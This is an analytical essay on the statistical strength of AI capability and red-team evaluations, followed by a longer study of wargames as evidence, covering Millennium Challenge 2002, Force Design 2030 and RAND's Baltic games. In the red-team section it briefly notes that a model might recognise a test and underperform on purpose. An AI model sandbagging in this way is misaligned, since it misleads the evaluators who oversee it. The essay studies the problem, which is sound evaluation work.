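Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive power curves, which give the chance that a test will clear a model whose true success rate is below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 0.5 per cent is below a threshold of 1 per cent, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 trials without a success. Testers who run the minimum number of trials will usually fail to clear such a model, and a reader may mistake that for evidence of danger.

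Running hundreds of trials is expensive when each one takes an AI model hours or needs an expert to mark it. The paper proposes a sequential test to reduce the number needed. After each trial, the testers recalculate the likelihood ratio between a high and a low success rate, and they stop when it crosses one of two limits set beforehand. When the ability is absent, this gives the same guarantees with up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average. Testers who stop whenever the results look good get no such guarantees.

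Savings of this kind also depend on the question. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) reports that sequential testing cut computation by 80 per cent on a public leaderboard of models that handle images and text. But the aim was to estimate ordinary scores to within a few points, and that precision is little help in looking for an event that happens once in a thousand attempts.

Testing for many dangers at once raises the chance of wrongly clearing a model on at least one of them. If a model has ten dangerous abilities, each exactly at the threshold, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is 40 per cent if the tests are independent and could be as high as 50 per cent if they are not. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which leaves 0.5 per cent for each of the ten. If the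 threshold is a 1 per cent success rate, clearing each ability then takes 528 trials without a success, up from 299. The paper also adapts the Simes correction, which is less strict because it takes account of how the results rank against each other.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tools to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting that models lacked an ability had too little statistical power for the thresholds their policy claims implied. The models may still lack those abilities, but the evaluations ran too few trials to support the claims, even if the tasks resembled real ones.

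### What a red team can prove

A red team attacks a model to see whether it will produce something harmful. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses likelihood ratios to calculate how strongly a test with no harmful outputs counts as evidence. Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model produces harmful output at a given rate with the hypothesis that it does so half as often.

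AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts, is a good test of this kind for common harms. If the two rates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, which would reduce a 10 per cent probability of the higher rate to 0.8 per cent. If the rates are ten times lower, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 7.9 per cent. The number of prompts required rises in proportion as the harm becomes rarer:

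| Harm rate | Prompts needed to keep the chance of a clean result below 5% at that rate | Prompts needed for a clean result to cut the odds tenfold | Prompts needed for a clean result to cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur looked at eight widely used test sets, the largest of which has 2,100 items. Seven have at least 299 items, which by this standard is enough to test for harms that occur once in a hundred prompts. None has enough to test for harms that occur once in a thousand. The comparison is rough because it counts items without considering what they measure. One of the seven is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, and a model could do well on it and still write something harmful.

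The harm rates are also assumptions. Kaur says the true rates for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers are contested and largely unmeasured, and claims only that if they are low enough, no affordable set of prompts can certify that the dangers are absent. Developers would then need another kind of evidence.

Kaur's most surprising claim is that a clean result can be stronger evidence than one harmful output. At a rate of 1 per cent and with 520 prompts, it is 1.4 times as strong. But at that rate both results favour the safer hypothesis, because a model at the higher rate would be expected to produce about five harmful outputs and one at the lower rate between two and three. Kaur acknowledges this in the derivation, but a reader of the summary could easily take the claim to mean that a clean test outweighs proof of danger. One reproducible example nearly settles whether the model can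 produce the output at all, and a clean result hardly helps to answer that question.

A test large enough to set an upper limit on one model's harm rate may still be too small to show that a new model is safer than an old one. With 520 prompts for each model, testers have only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. They would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80 per cent chance.

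Skilled attackers can test a model far better than a fixed list of prompts can. If their attacks succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones, one failed campaign is as strong evidence of safety as 4,400 listed prompts at a harm rate of one in a thousand. If the attacks also succeed against 85 per cent of safe models, even five failed campaigns are weaker evidence than one was in the first case. If both figures are 90 per cent, a failure provides no evidence, just like the rule-out test that every kind of model passes equally often. Judging how informative a failed attack is therefore requires its success rates against both safe and unsafe models.

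Kaur recommends estimating the success rate against unsafe models by trying the procedure on a reference model known to have the ability. Developers often have such a model but rarely publish the result. The rate against safe models is harder to estimate, because someone must first establish that a model is safe. A model that recognises a test and underperforms on purpose would make the procedure look more informative than it is, unless the reference model did the same.

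Trials are easy to overcount. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the previous reply, has run one trial. Prompts written from a shared template also tend to succeed or fail together. If each template yields 25 prompts and results from the same template have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand prompts provide about as much information as 290 independent ones.

Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model is a real example of an unclear count. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and found that four prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal. The report does not give the number of harmful responses. Kaur points out that the rate per response is the one that matters for release, because users receive responses, and that nobody can calculate it from the published figures.

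Even a large enough count would not show whether a result applies to tasks outside the sample. Kaur compared two sets of attack prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that real users had put to chatbots. On two measures of similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as close to one another as to the users' questions. This shows that the prompts are a poor sample of ordinary use, which they were never meant to represent. They may closely resemble what attackers write, but checking that would take a large public collection of real attacks, which does not seem to exist.

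### Two tests that nobody can rank

The statistician David Blackwell showed in 1951 that one test is more informative than another for every decision only in a special case.

Suppose that a model is equally likely to be weak, middling or strong. Only a weak model is safe to release to the public, and only a strong one is fit for difficult research. A laboratory has an easy test, which middling and strong models pass, and a hard test, which only strong models pass. Neither test ever makes a mistake. The laboratory wants to make the right choice as often as possible:

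| Evidence | Right about public release | Right about research work |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 67% | 67% |
| Easy test | 100% | 67% |
| Hard test | 67% | 100% |
| Both tests | 100% | 100% |

Without a test, the laboratory's best choice is to refuse in both cases, which is right two times out of three. The easy test settles the release decision because it separates weak models from the rest. It doesn't help with the research decision, because the laboratory would refuse anyway after a fail, and after a pass the model is as likely to be middling as strong. The hard test settles the research decision but not the release decision, because after a fail the laboratory still cannot tell a weak model, which it could release, from a middling one, which it should not.

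Blackwell proved that one test is at least as useful as another for every possible decision only if someone could reproduce the second test's results by adding random noise to the first test's results, without examining the subject again. Neither test here meets that condition. The easy test gives the same result for middling and strong models, so no processing of that result could recover the difference that the hard test detects. The hard test likewise fails to distinguish weak models from middling ones.

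In the special case where one result is a summary of another, such as a pass or fail mark derived from a full score, the fuller result is at least as useful for every decision, provided that the user can interpret it. Someone who reuses a test should therefore ask for the original record. The pass or fail mark keeps only the distinction that mattered for the first decision, and the new decision may depend on a different one.

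### Four assumptions at 90 per cent

When applying a result to a different question requires several assumptions, the doubts about them add up. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides a capability evaluation, a test of what an AI model can do when pushed, into four steps. Developers choose a measure of the risk, build a substitute task that resembles the harmful one or includes easier parts of it, draw out the model's best performance on that task, and extrapolate to real use. To treat a model's failure on the task as evidence of low risk, they must assume that the measure captures the harm, that a dangerous model could do the substitute task, that they brought out the model's full ability, and that the result holds under the conditions of release.

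Suppose each of the four assumptions is 90 per cent likely to be true. If they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66 per cent. But they may not be independent, and then the developers can guarantee only a 60 per cent chance. Each assumption has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and in the worst case the failures never coincide, so the chances add up to 40 per cent. In the best case all four fail together or not at all, and the chance that all hold is 90 per cent. With ten such assumptions, the guaranteed minimum is zero.

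A false assumption can leave the developers knowing no more than they did before the test, though it does not make the model dangerous. In the toxin example, suppose that after the model fails the test they are 60 per cent sure that all the assumptions hold. The probability of danger is 1.1 per cent if they all hold and stays at 10 per cent if any is false, so the weighted average is 4.7 per cent, just under the 5 per cent threshold. If the developers were only 85 per cent sure of one of the assumptions, the guaranteed probability that all of them hold would fall to 55 per cent. The average would then be 5.1 per cent, and they should not release the model.

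A better test would not help much. Even if a fail proved that the model was harmless whenever the assumptions held, the 40 per cent chance that they did not hold would leave a 4 per cent probability of danger. To get below the 0.1 per cent bar, the developers would have to be at least 99 per cent sure that all four assumptions held.

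## What a wargame can and cannot be evidence for

A test of an AI model may depend on four linking assumptions, while a wargame depends on many more, about weapons, weather, politics and the enemy's intentions. Its designers can seldom estimate the probability that any of them is true. Military staffs still use wargames because some of their questions are about how people would decide in a conflict that has not happened. The result's value as evidence depends on how the designers built the game, who ruled on the moves and how many times people played it.

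### From orders to outcomes

Peter Perla, an analyst at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, defines a wargame as a game in which opposing players' decisions shape events and those events shape their later decisions. He counts six parts in every game: objectives, a scenario, a database, models, rules and players. Weuve, Perla and colleagues note in *Wargame Pathologies* (2004) that a professional game usually needs analysis too.

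Suppose a navy wants to find the weak points in its plan for supplying a blockaded island. That objective should determine the rest of the wargame's design. The scenario describes to the players how the blockade began, what each side wants, which forces it has and who commands whom. The database holds figures such as ship speeds and missile ranges. The models, usually tables or formulas, turn those figures into results, such as the chance that a missile hits a freighter. The rules specify the order of play and how the umpires should translate the players' orders into inputs the models can use.

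The players divide into Blue, the friendly side, and Red, the enemy. In the classic form of the game, each team has a map of what its own forces could see, and only the umpires' map shows where everything is. Each turn, the teams give orders and the umpires adjudicate, or rule on what the orders achieve. In a variant that Marine Corps gamers described in *Conversations with Wargamers* (Perla and Markowitz, 2009), the teams plan in secret but then discuss openly what would have happened, and the umpires rule only if the teams cannot agree. Afterwards, analysts try to explain why the players chose as they did and how their choices led to the outcome.

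The method of adjudication largely determines what a wargame's outcome means. Robert Rubel's *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), written when he chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, distinguishes rigid from free assessment. Under rigid assessment, fixed rules and tables settle every result. If they represent combat well, an analyst can start from the outcome and work back to its causes. Under free assessment, the umpires use their judgement, and they may need to create a situation the game's sponsor wants to study. If the objective requires a damaged convoy on the third day, they decide what must have happened to damage it. Players can still discover a flaw in their plan, but Rubel says nobody can use such a game to see who would win.

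### Matching the game to its purpose

Elizabeth Bartels, who studies wargames at RAND, a US research institute, wrote *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016) for the officials who commission them. She explains that broad questions tend to produce topics for further study, while focused questions tend to produce specific hypotheses. Designers keep only the details that bear on the question, so a game about bargaining between ministries may need no combat model. In *Building a Pipeline of Wargaming Talent* (2018), she adds that designers need years to learn which kind of game suits which problem.

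Jeff Appleget and Robert Burks, who teach wargaming at the Naval Postgraduate School, sort games by who should benefit. In their chapter of *Forging Wargamers*, edited by Bae (2022), they explain that some games give the players knowledge or practice, whereas analytical games give the sponsor findings. The table combines their distinctions with those of Bartels and Rubel:

| Purpose | How designers build the game | What it yields | What it leaves open |
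|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | They make sure players meet the situations they need to practise | Players with more knowledge or experience | How the forces would fare if nobody steered events |
| Exploring a problem | They ask a broad question and leave players free to answer it | Issues and options for further study | Which option is best |
| Developing a concept | They set a motivated opponent against a new idea | Weaknesses, variations and hypotheses | How often the idea would succeed |
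| Evaluating an option | They give every option the same starting conditions and enemy | A comparison under stated assumptions | Whether the assumptions are true |

Even in an evaluation, players mostly contribute plans and decisions. Appleget and Burks recommend using a wargame to work out how a commander would fight with each possible force, then entering those plans into a computer simulation to estimate how well each force would do. Bartels's rule of thumb is that a wargame is the wrong method if the sponsor wants a number.

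In *Wargames*, Haffa and Patton (2001) draw on their experience as players and assessors in the US services' large annual games to claim that no single game can train fighters, inform outsiders, test concepts and evaluate future forces equally well. They offer little argument for this, but the island game shows why it is plausible. An instructor wants Red to attack the convoy so that every student must respond, while an analyst comparing escort forces must let the convoy through if Red fails to find it. An admiral hoping to impress visiting legislators wants the plan to work, but a planner looking for its weak points wants to push it until it fails.

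A game can still serve a second purpose if the relevant part of it is sound. A game about command and control, for example, may be good evidence about a staff's communications even if it is poor evidence about its ships. Rubel points out that the players in such games really do send each other orders and reports. Any delay or misunderstanding between them is therefore real, even if the simulated battle is crude.

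### One path among many

Suppose the navy plays its island game once and the supplies get through. The players have followed one path through the scenario and learned little about the others. Haffa and Patton describe a game in which Blue's naval commander kept the fleet out of the shallow water beside a peninsula, fearing mines and submarines that were not there. Blue eventually won, but nobody learned how well ships would survive in shallow water, which the navy needed to know.

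Luck can also decide a wargame's result. In a board game at the Naval War College, a small Red force battered a larger Blue fleet by rolling a one or a two on a ten-sided die five times in a row. The chance of that is about 3 in 10,000. Analysts who run a simulation thousands of times can see that such a result is rare, but people who play once have nothing to compare it with. Rubel also doubts that dice can represent the factors the designers did not model. If a missile is 99 per cent reliable mechanically and the rules give it an 80 per cent chance of hitting, the other 19 points represent things like operators' mistakes and skilful evasion. Five lucky rolls in a row would then represent a run of human error that is probably much rarer in reality.

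A different team might have chosen a different route. Players also take risks they would avoid in war, because nobody dies and they don't need any forces left after the last move. Rubel recalls that Blue players in Cold War games often lost amphibious groups by leaving them in exposed positions. After a single play, analysts cannot tell how much of the result came from the plan and how much from the skill and boldness of the team that played it.

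Designers also choose a scenario to raise certain questions, and that choice may distort the answers. The Naval War College's Global 2000 game was about fast decision-making over computer networks. A small group of experts played the national leadership, and under pressure from the game's directors they quickly approved aggressive action. This let Blue's commanders strike first and win a crushing victory, and the official report praised the speed of networked command. Rubel, who watched the game, thought the leadership's part was so unrealistic that it invalidated the praise.

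Even if every play of a wargame were a fair sample of what might happen, one success would rule out only success rates below 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ten successes in ten plays would rule out rates below 74 per cent, but only for the same scenario and rules and for similar players.

Rubel concludes that knowledge from a game is "indicative". It points to possible events and causes, and someone must judge whether they apply to the real situation. Engineers can calculate the strength of a bridge because they understand its parts, but staffs turn to wargames when they understand a problem too poorly to calculate an answer, and playing a game does not remove that uncertainty. Schwabe (1994), in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*, likewise says that a good game produces understanding and is not a method for finding solutions.

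### What one play can establish

A single play can still settle some questions. If Red sinks the convoy by a route that the planners had thought impassable, the plan may have a serious gap, and the planners can look into it without knowing how often Red would succeed. The main assumption is that Red could make the same moves in reality. If the umpire let Red's submarines travel too fast, the game would show a danger that doesn't exist.

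Players are also good at noticing what planners forgot. In the Army After Next games, set about twenty years in the future, players realised that the army had no practical way to store enough energy to run its proposed vehicles for as long as it wanted without refuelling. In a homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally rather than wait for it to arrive. Neither finding depends on how realistic the game was, because the evidence comes from outside it. Engineers can calculate the energy, and lawyers can read the rules.

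For this reason, sponsors may learn more from a defeat than from a victory. Haffa and Patton compare a useful game to a manufacturer's test that runs a car without oil changes until the engine seizes, to find out which parts to improve. But people can misread defeats as well. Rubel imagines two games in which Blue loses several littoral combat ships, which are warships for coastal waters. In one, the umpires assess the ships' defences carefully, while in the other they sink the ships on purpose to see how the command staff handles the reports. An analyst who counted both games as evidence that the ships are vulnerable would raise a false alarm.

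### Repeated games and experiments

To find out how often something happens, or what causes it, designers have to repeat a game and control what varies. In an experimental wargame, many teams play the same short scenario, and the designers change one feature for a randomly chosen half. Suppose 20 teams in the island game learn that Red has long-range missiles and 20 do not. If 14 of the informed teams delay the convoy and only 6 of the others do, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 3 per cent of the time. With five teams in each group, chance would produce a split of four against one, or wider, about one time in five.

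Rubel accepts that simple games, repeated in this way, have produced valid statistical data about command and control, and he cites the Naval War College's Scud Hunt experiment. In *Forging Wargamers*, the social scientists Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen argue that analytical games let researchers study problems with contingent outcomes, which traditional methods handle poorly, and give several recent examples. The Hoover Institution at Stanford University has been building an open archive of wargames and their data. It argues that games cannot predict what will happen in a crisis but can help explain why players reached one outcome rather than another, and that researchers should look for patterns across many games.

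A controlled experiment can support a claim about what changed the players' choices. Applying that claim to a real government still requires assuming that ministers would respond as the players did. Designers usually have to simplify a game to make it practical to run dozens of times, and they may leave out pressures that would matter in a crisis.

Players who return may also learn how the game works instead of how war works. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who played a computer game called NAVTAG with his radars off until the program switched from two-minute turns to 30-second ones. He knew from the switch that missiles were on their way, so he turned on his radars and fired. His results would have been weak evidence of how he would detect an attack at sea.

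Combining results from different games is harder still. Haffa and Patton think it a good sign when separate services, using different scenarios, reach the same insight. Rubel is more cautious, describing a military organisation that gave a finding more weight the more often it came up. In practice it was counting comments by senior experts, many of whom attended game after game. Agreement is stronger evidence if the games had different experts, umpires and models, just as several safety tests are stronger evidence if they do not share a fault.

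Rubel prefers to fit findings together rather than count them. One game may reveal poor arrangements for calling in air support, and another may reveal a shortage of the right weapons. In a later article for War on the Rocks, Bartels suggests linking games to other kinds of research. An office that needs a new technology could use a game to identify candidates, then model the most promising ones.

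### How professional games go wrong

Weuve and colleagues, designers from CNA and the Naval War College, listed ways professional wargames can fail. They began with games they remembered, then considered what could go wrong with each part of a game. Their study is a guide to what to look for, but they did not estimate how common each fault is.

Rubel, who contributed an essay to the study, thinks the most basic fault is calling a discussion a wargame. Insiders call this a BOGSAT, short for "bunch of guys sitting around a table". The players move no forces and the umpires have nothing to rule on, yet the report may still contain the words "the game demonstrated". Rubel distinguishes the two by checking whether the report covers plans, decisions and battles or only what people said. Experts' opinions are also evidence, but in a BOGSAT no opponent has tested them.

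Other results depend on assumptions that nobody recorded. For example, umpires may let a marine brigade join its equipment at sea although nobody has shown that it can. Rubel thinks this is reasonable in a game about future forces, provided that the umpires keep track of their assumptions. If they do not, neither analysts nor the senior officials who read the report can tell which results depend on the assumption.

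An assumption in a computer model can go unnoticed for years. Rubel's colleagues used the Rand Strategic Assessment System to judge moves in a large game for war college students, and the players commanding Blue's aircraft kept complaining about the results. The complaints led the staff to discover that the program gave Blue's tactical aircraft only 25 per cent effectiveness at night. Programmers had apparently written that rule before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles came into use, and had left it unchanged when they updated the rest of the system. The error was towards false alarm, because it made Blue's air power look weaker than it was. Analysts running the program without players might have had no such warning. Rubel worried about what decisions people had based on the program in the meantime, though he names none.

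A model can also become unsuitable when designers give it a bigger role. Weuve and colleagues give the example of a simple air combat model that may work well for supplying inputs to a logistics game but be too crude for a game about air combat.

Haffa and Patton describe a US Air Force game that gave false reassurance. It was meant to test a plan for sending small fighter forces to primitive bases, where they would use advanced anti-armour weapons to stop an invading army. Earlier that year, RAND researchers had suggested that these weapons might achieve only a fraction of their advertised kill rate against a clever enemy in difficult terrain. The umpires nevertheless relied on earlier model runs that assumed a higher rate, and did not check whether enough weapons would arrive if more missed. At a quarter of the assumed rate, the force would have needed four times as many weapons to destroy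 the same number of vehicles. The game contributed to a finding that the plan was workable, although it had not tested the plan's two most doubtful assumptions.

Weuve and colleagues warn against reporting that a game "validated the concept". They call this a conclusion without analysis, and probably a bad one, because games raise issues for study rather than prove lessons.

The study defines a healthy game as one that meets its objectives, provided that a game could meet them, and a pathology as the reason a game does not. This suits designers, who need to know what to fix. The study acknowledges that a healthy game can have harmful side effects, for instance on how an institution uses games in general. But the definition does not cover later misuse of the result. If the island game found the weak points in the supply plan, it was healthy, and it remains so even if an official cites it five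 years later as a reason to buy fewer escorts. The study's checklist covers reusing a model in another game but not reusing a result for another decision, even though the discussions behind the study began with the misuse of wargames.

Designers cannot prevent such misuse, but they can make it easier to detect. Bartels urges them to explain a game's design in the report, because readers who were not there may have to judge whether the results apply to a different problem. Appleget and Burks require their students to agree on a written list of constraints, limitations and assumptions with each sponsor. For example, Cold War studies of future forces usually assumed that nobody would use nuclear weapons. A reader who sees that assumption written down knows the results do not cover a nuclear crisis.

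## Military decisions justified by games and trials built for other ends

A written list of assumptions helps only if people consult it when they use the result for a new decision. In four American cases since 2002, officials or analysts cited games or trials to support a military choice, and others disputed the connection.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Between 24 July and 15 August 2002, US Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the services to fight together, ran Millennium Challenge 2002, the largest joint experiment the American military had attempted. It cost $250 million and involved about 13,500 people, with live troops at nine sites and simulations at 17. The command designed it to assess whether a joint task force could carry out "rapid decisive operations" within the decade. These operations were meant to defeat an enemy quickly by attacking its will and cohesion instead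 of wearing down its army.

In *Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002), an analyst at the command sets out the hypothesis that a force with the equipment of 2007 could conduct such operations against a determined enemy if it had a better headquarters, "operational net assessment" and "effects-based operations". Operational net assessment is a shared body of analysis that treats the enemy as a system of political, economic and military parts. Effects-based operations combine force with diplomatic, economic and information measures to change what the enemy does.

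To test this hypothesis, the planners needed an enemy that was free to win. But Congress had told the command to include live troops as well as simulation, and the command wanted the exercise to give those troops some training. General William Kernan, who led the command, described the difficulty at a press briefing published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Because of real operations, the services could spare C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours. Controllers can pause or rerun a simulated battle, but live paratroopers had to jump while the aircraft were available, whatever the simulated enemy was doing.

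The planning papers did not make clear which purpose had priority. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper (2002) points out that the purpose was to "demonstrate and assess" the concept in one paper and to explore it in another. The analysis plan defined success as validating, refining, modifying or revising the concept, but not rejecting it.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, a regional power in the Gulf. In *Millennium Challenge*, Zenko (2015), who interviewed most of the senior officials, reports that Kernan had promised free play and said Red could win. When Blue issued an ultimatum that Red could not accept, Van Riper struck first. He fired missiles from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, and sent in speedboats full of explosives. By Zenko's account, he sank 19 ships, including the aircraft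 carrier, in five or ten minutes.

Kernan had the fleet refloated because live troops were waiting to practise a forced landing. Restarting a game is ordinary practice and does little harm to the evidence if the analysts keep the first result. The restrictions on Red did more harm, both those in force from the start and those that followed. Van Riper's report, which the Pentagon declassified in part in 2024, lists many of them along with the reasons the controllers gave:

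| Restriction on Red | Controllers' reason | What Blue's success could no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| No major attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. | Too few staff to run the event around the clock | Whether Blue could withstand continuous pressure |
| No shooting down of a civil transport aircraft during Blue's deployment | The computer handling Blue's schedule could not stop or change its run | Whether Blue's forces could arrive on time under attack |
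| No chemical weapons | Their use did not fit the Red commander's character as written, and Blue's response was too secret for the event | Whether Blue could land against an enemy willing to use them |
| Air defences to switch on their radars and absorb Blue's strikes | The live landings had to go ahead | Whether Blue could find and destroy defences that hid |
| Troops on two of four disputed islands to surrender | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four | Whether Blue could have taken the islands |

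From 29 July the exercise director sent instructions directly to the officer acting as Red's chief of staff, and Van Riper soon stepped down as commander. He wrote that from 29 July on, Blue no longer faced a thinking enemy who could win. Joint Forces Command acknowledged in its final report, as quoted by Zenko, that the end state "was scripted" and that this ensured a Blue victory.

Zenko writes that after the press reported Van Riper's complaint, officials emphasised that the event had validated all 11 major concepts. Kernan was more careful in his briefing of 17 September, saying that only two of the four main concepts were going forward as "sort of certified" to the council that approves joint requirements. He said that effects-based operations needed more work and that the tools for operational net assessment did not exist yet. He recommended immediate investment in two systems, one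 for sharing information and one that let a commander plan while travelling. Myers also conceded that the force could not yet conduct rapid decisive operations on the desired scale, but predicted that it could within the decade if the Pentagon adopted the recommendations.

Anyone who claims that the event validated the main concept must assume that Blue won because of it, but the script followed after 29 July is enough to explain the win. Slate quotes a retired colonel who liked the ideas but objected to the suggestion that "we've validated them, and now it's time to pay for them."

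Some of the evidence had an even weaker connection to the concepts. Blue's commander cited a planned special forces raid as a sign that operational net assessment worked. According to Van Riper, the control group had directly supplied the information behind the raid, and staff later worked backwards to tie it to the assessment's database. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* (2002), the general in charge of the air component reported major success for a task force of stealthy F/A-22 fighters and B-2 bombers against an enemy with advanced anti-aircraft missiles. But the simulation made some of those missiles easier to hit than they should have been, and controllers had ordered air defence crews to show themselves. That success is weak evidence of how the aircraft would do against crews trying to survive.

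Kernan replied that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. In one episode the controllers forced Blue into a risky raid on short notice. Kernan said they wanted to see whether the commander could gather intelligence, decide and get orders to his subordinates in time, and did not much care whether the raid succeeded. This is a good but partial answer, since the staff's messages were real even though the enemy was scripted. Kernan reported that the commander stayed in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders while flying across the country, apart from about 15 minutes when he changed from aircraft to ship.

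The recommendation to buy the information-sharing system also assumed that the services could adopt it without too much difficulty or expense. Joint Forces Command had given every participant the same hardware and software, so nobody had to connect the different systems that the services already owned. Kernan described this as a blessing and said that the command would still have to look at how to integrate existing systems. The trial showed what officers could do with a common system, but not how hard or expensive it would be to give them one.

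Van Riper accepted that the event might have helped to develop some procedures and techniques, though he thought it credible only as a training exercise. The two men therefore disagreed less about the headquarters equipment than about the concepts it was meant to support.

People have also used Red's early success as evidence, which has its own problems. The National Security Archive (2024), a research organisation, publicised Van Riper's report, which its fellow Nate Jones had requested, as a warning that the US military was vulnerable to low-tech warfare. But the live ships had to keep to training lanes close to the coast, and the software moved the simulated fleet to match. This put Blue's ships in plain view of the shore, whereas Kernan said that the navy would normally fight from over the horizon. Controllers had also switched off some of the ships' automatic defences because these kept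 firing at simulated commercial traffic.

Van Riper's report describes a partial check on the damage to Blue's fleet. A retired navy officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare had estimated the losses. When analysts found that the simulation did not let Blue shoot down missiles launched from aircraft, he removed all the hits by those missiles, and the number of ships lost fell by only one. The controllers' official count was four ships lost, none of them a major warship. Van Riper says they arrived at it by working out how many ships Blue needed to continue. The officer's correction makes the defeat more credible, but it does not account for the fleet being positioned nearer than the horizon.

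The attack is better evidence about Blue's staff than about its ships. An intelligence summary dated 15 July had described Red's aircraft practising over water, apparently so that air- and surface-launched missiles would reach an important American ship at almost the same time. Blue was still unprepared when the attack came, and that finding holds even if the simulation exaggerated the damage.

### Force Design 2030

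Van Riper later became a prominent critic of his own service. In March 2020 General David Berger, the head of the Marine Corps, published *Force Design 2030*, a plan to give up all the Corps's tanks and cut its cannon artillery batteries from 21 to five. The Corps would spend the savings on new equipment, including 14 more rocket and missile batteries.

The plan drew on wargames held in 2018 and 2019 about fighting an opponent of comparable strength, such as China. Military Times (2020) reported that the Corps concluded from them that the unit that shoots first has a "decisive advantage", and that forces that can operate inside the range of an enemy's long-range weapons are more useful than forces that must move quickly beyond it.

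The newspaper reported that the games "helped inform" the decision, but they were not its only basis. Soon after taking over in July 2019, Berger wrote, in a passage quoted by 19FortyFive, that he was already convinced the existing force, designed for large amphibious landings, was no longer what the country needed. He may still have learned from the games, but his conviction and the games are not independent pieces of evidence if the people who held it also chose the scenarios.

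The two lessons supported giving up tanks only if the Corps assumed that a war with China should decide how it equips itself, and it was fairly open about this assumption. Berger wrote in his report that tanks were unsuitable for the Corps's highest-priority challenges and that the army would continue to provide heavy armour. His case against tanks therefore covers only one kind of war, and assumes that army tanks would be available when marines needed them in another.

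Berger also wrote that, even after the studies, he was not confident the Corps had identified everything it needed to move and supply small units scattered along a contested coast. The games' second lesson depends on being able to do so, because marines within range of Chinese missiles will not remain useful for long without food, fuel and ammunition. He called for more games, analysis and experiments, but the Corps began to give up its tanks without waiting for them.

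Van Riper and other retired generals argued that the Corps was giving up proven weapons before it had tested or bought replacements, and that it would be less able to respond to crises outside the western Pacific. The same issue arose in a smaller decision from the same period, over the navy's Mk VI patrol boats. Major General Tracy King of the Marine Corps said that wargames against countries such as Russia or China had shown the boats to be "not really needed". A writer on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog replied that a navy with duties around the world had needed small boats in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq, and that planners seldom get the war they prepare for. King's finding may well be right for the war in the game, but whether to scrap the boats depends on how likely other wars are, which a game about China cannot show.

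The Corps answered its critics partly by pointing to its work after 2020, when it ran further games and exercises, published annual updates, and in 2022 raised the number of cannon batteries it planned to keep. Berger also argued that he could not expect a larger budget, so the Corps had to give up old weapons to pay for new ones. The 2022 increase shows that the Corps was willing to revise its numbers, but a mistake about tanks would be harder to reverse because crews and maintenance skills disappear along with the vehicles.

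### RAND's Baltic games

The link between game and decision was closer in a series of games that RAND, the research institute, ran between summer 2014 and spring 2015. In *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* (2016), Shlapak and Johnson report using the games to examine what would happen if Russia soon invaded the NATO members Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. They also used them to explore what extra forces might prevent a quick Russian victory, so the study's proposal followed from a question they had examined in the games.

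The scenario gave NATO about a week's warning, enough to fly in light infantry and aircraft. Russia had 22 manoeuvre battalions, all with armoured or other vehicles, and NATO had 12. Seven of the 12 were Estonian and Latvian units with little transport and few anti-tank weapons, and NATO had no tanks in the field. Military and civilian experts played both sides.

In every play, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Tallinn or Riga, the Estonian and Latvian capitals, or both, within 36 to 60 hours. NATO's aircraft inflicted heavy losses but did not have time to stop the advance, because NATO had no heavy ground forces there to slow it. The Russian players sent their forces around NATO infantry that could not keep up.

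The geography makes this plausible, largely regardless of the game's rules. The main roads from the Russian border to the two capitals are roughly 200 to 275 kilometres long, so the invaders needed to average only about 3 to 8 kilometres an hour. NATO troops coming from Poland would have had to cover 325 kilometres to Riga and almost 600 to Tallinn, through a corridor between the Russian territory of Kaliningrad and Belarus. Different teams got similar results, which suggests that the outcome did not depend on one commander's skill. However, all the plays used the same scenario, so their agreement is not evidence that the scenario was right.

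Shlapak and Johnson concluded that NATO "cannot successfully defend the territory of its most exposed members", and called this finding unambiguous. They proposed a force of about seven brigades, three of them heavily armoured, ready to fight from the first day and costing perhaps $2.7 billion a year. Their video presentation *Rethinking Russia's Threat to NATO* (Shlapak and Johnson, 2016) presented the 60-hour result together with the case for an armoured force. Press coverage, such as the report that Small Wars Journal (2016) reprinted, led with the speed of the defeat.

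Some of the assumptions made NATO's position look worse and others made it look better. Shlapak and Johnson kept Polish troops at home to guard their own territory, partly as a limiting case to see how much help the Baltic states might need from further away. But NATO could use Swedish air bases, which they say made little difference to the results, and most of the Russian ground forces in Kaliningrad stayed in reserve. A reader cannot tell whether the remaining assumptions made the game pessimistic or optimistic overall, just as NASA's engineers could not rely on Crater to err on the safe side outside its tested range.

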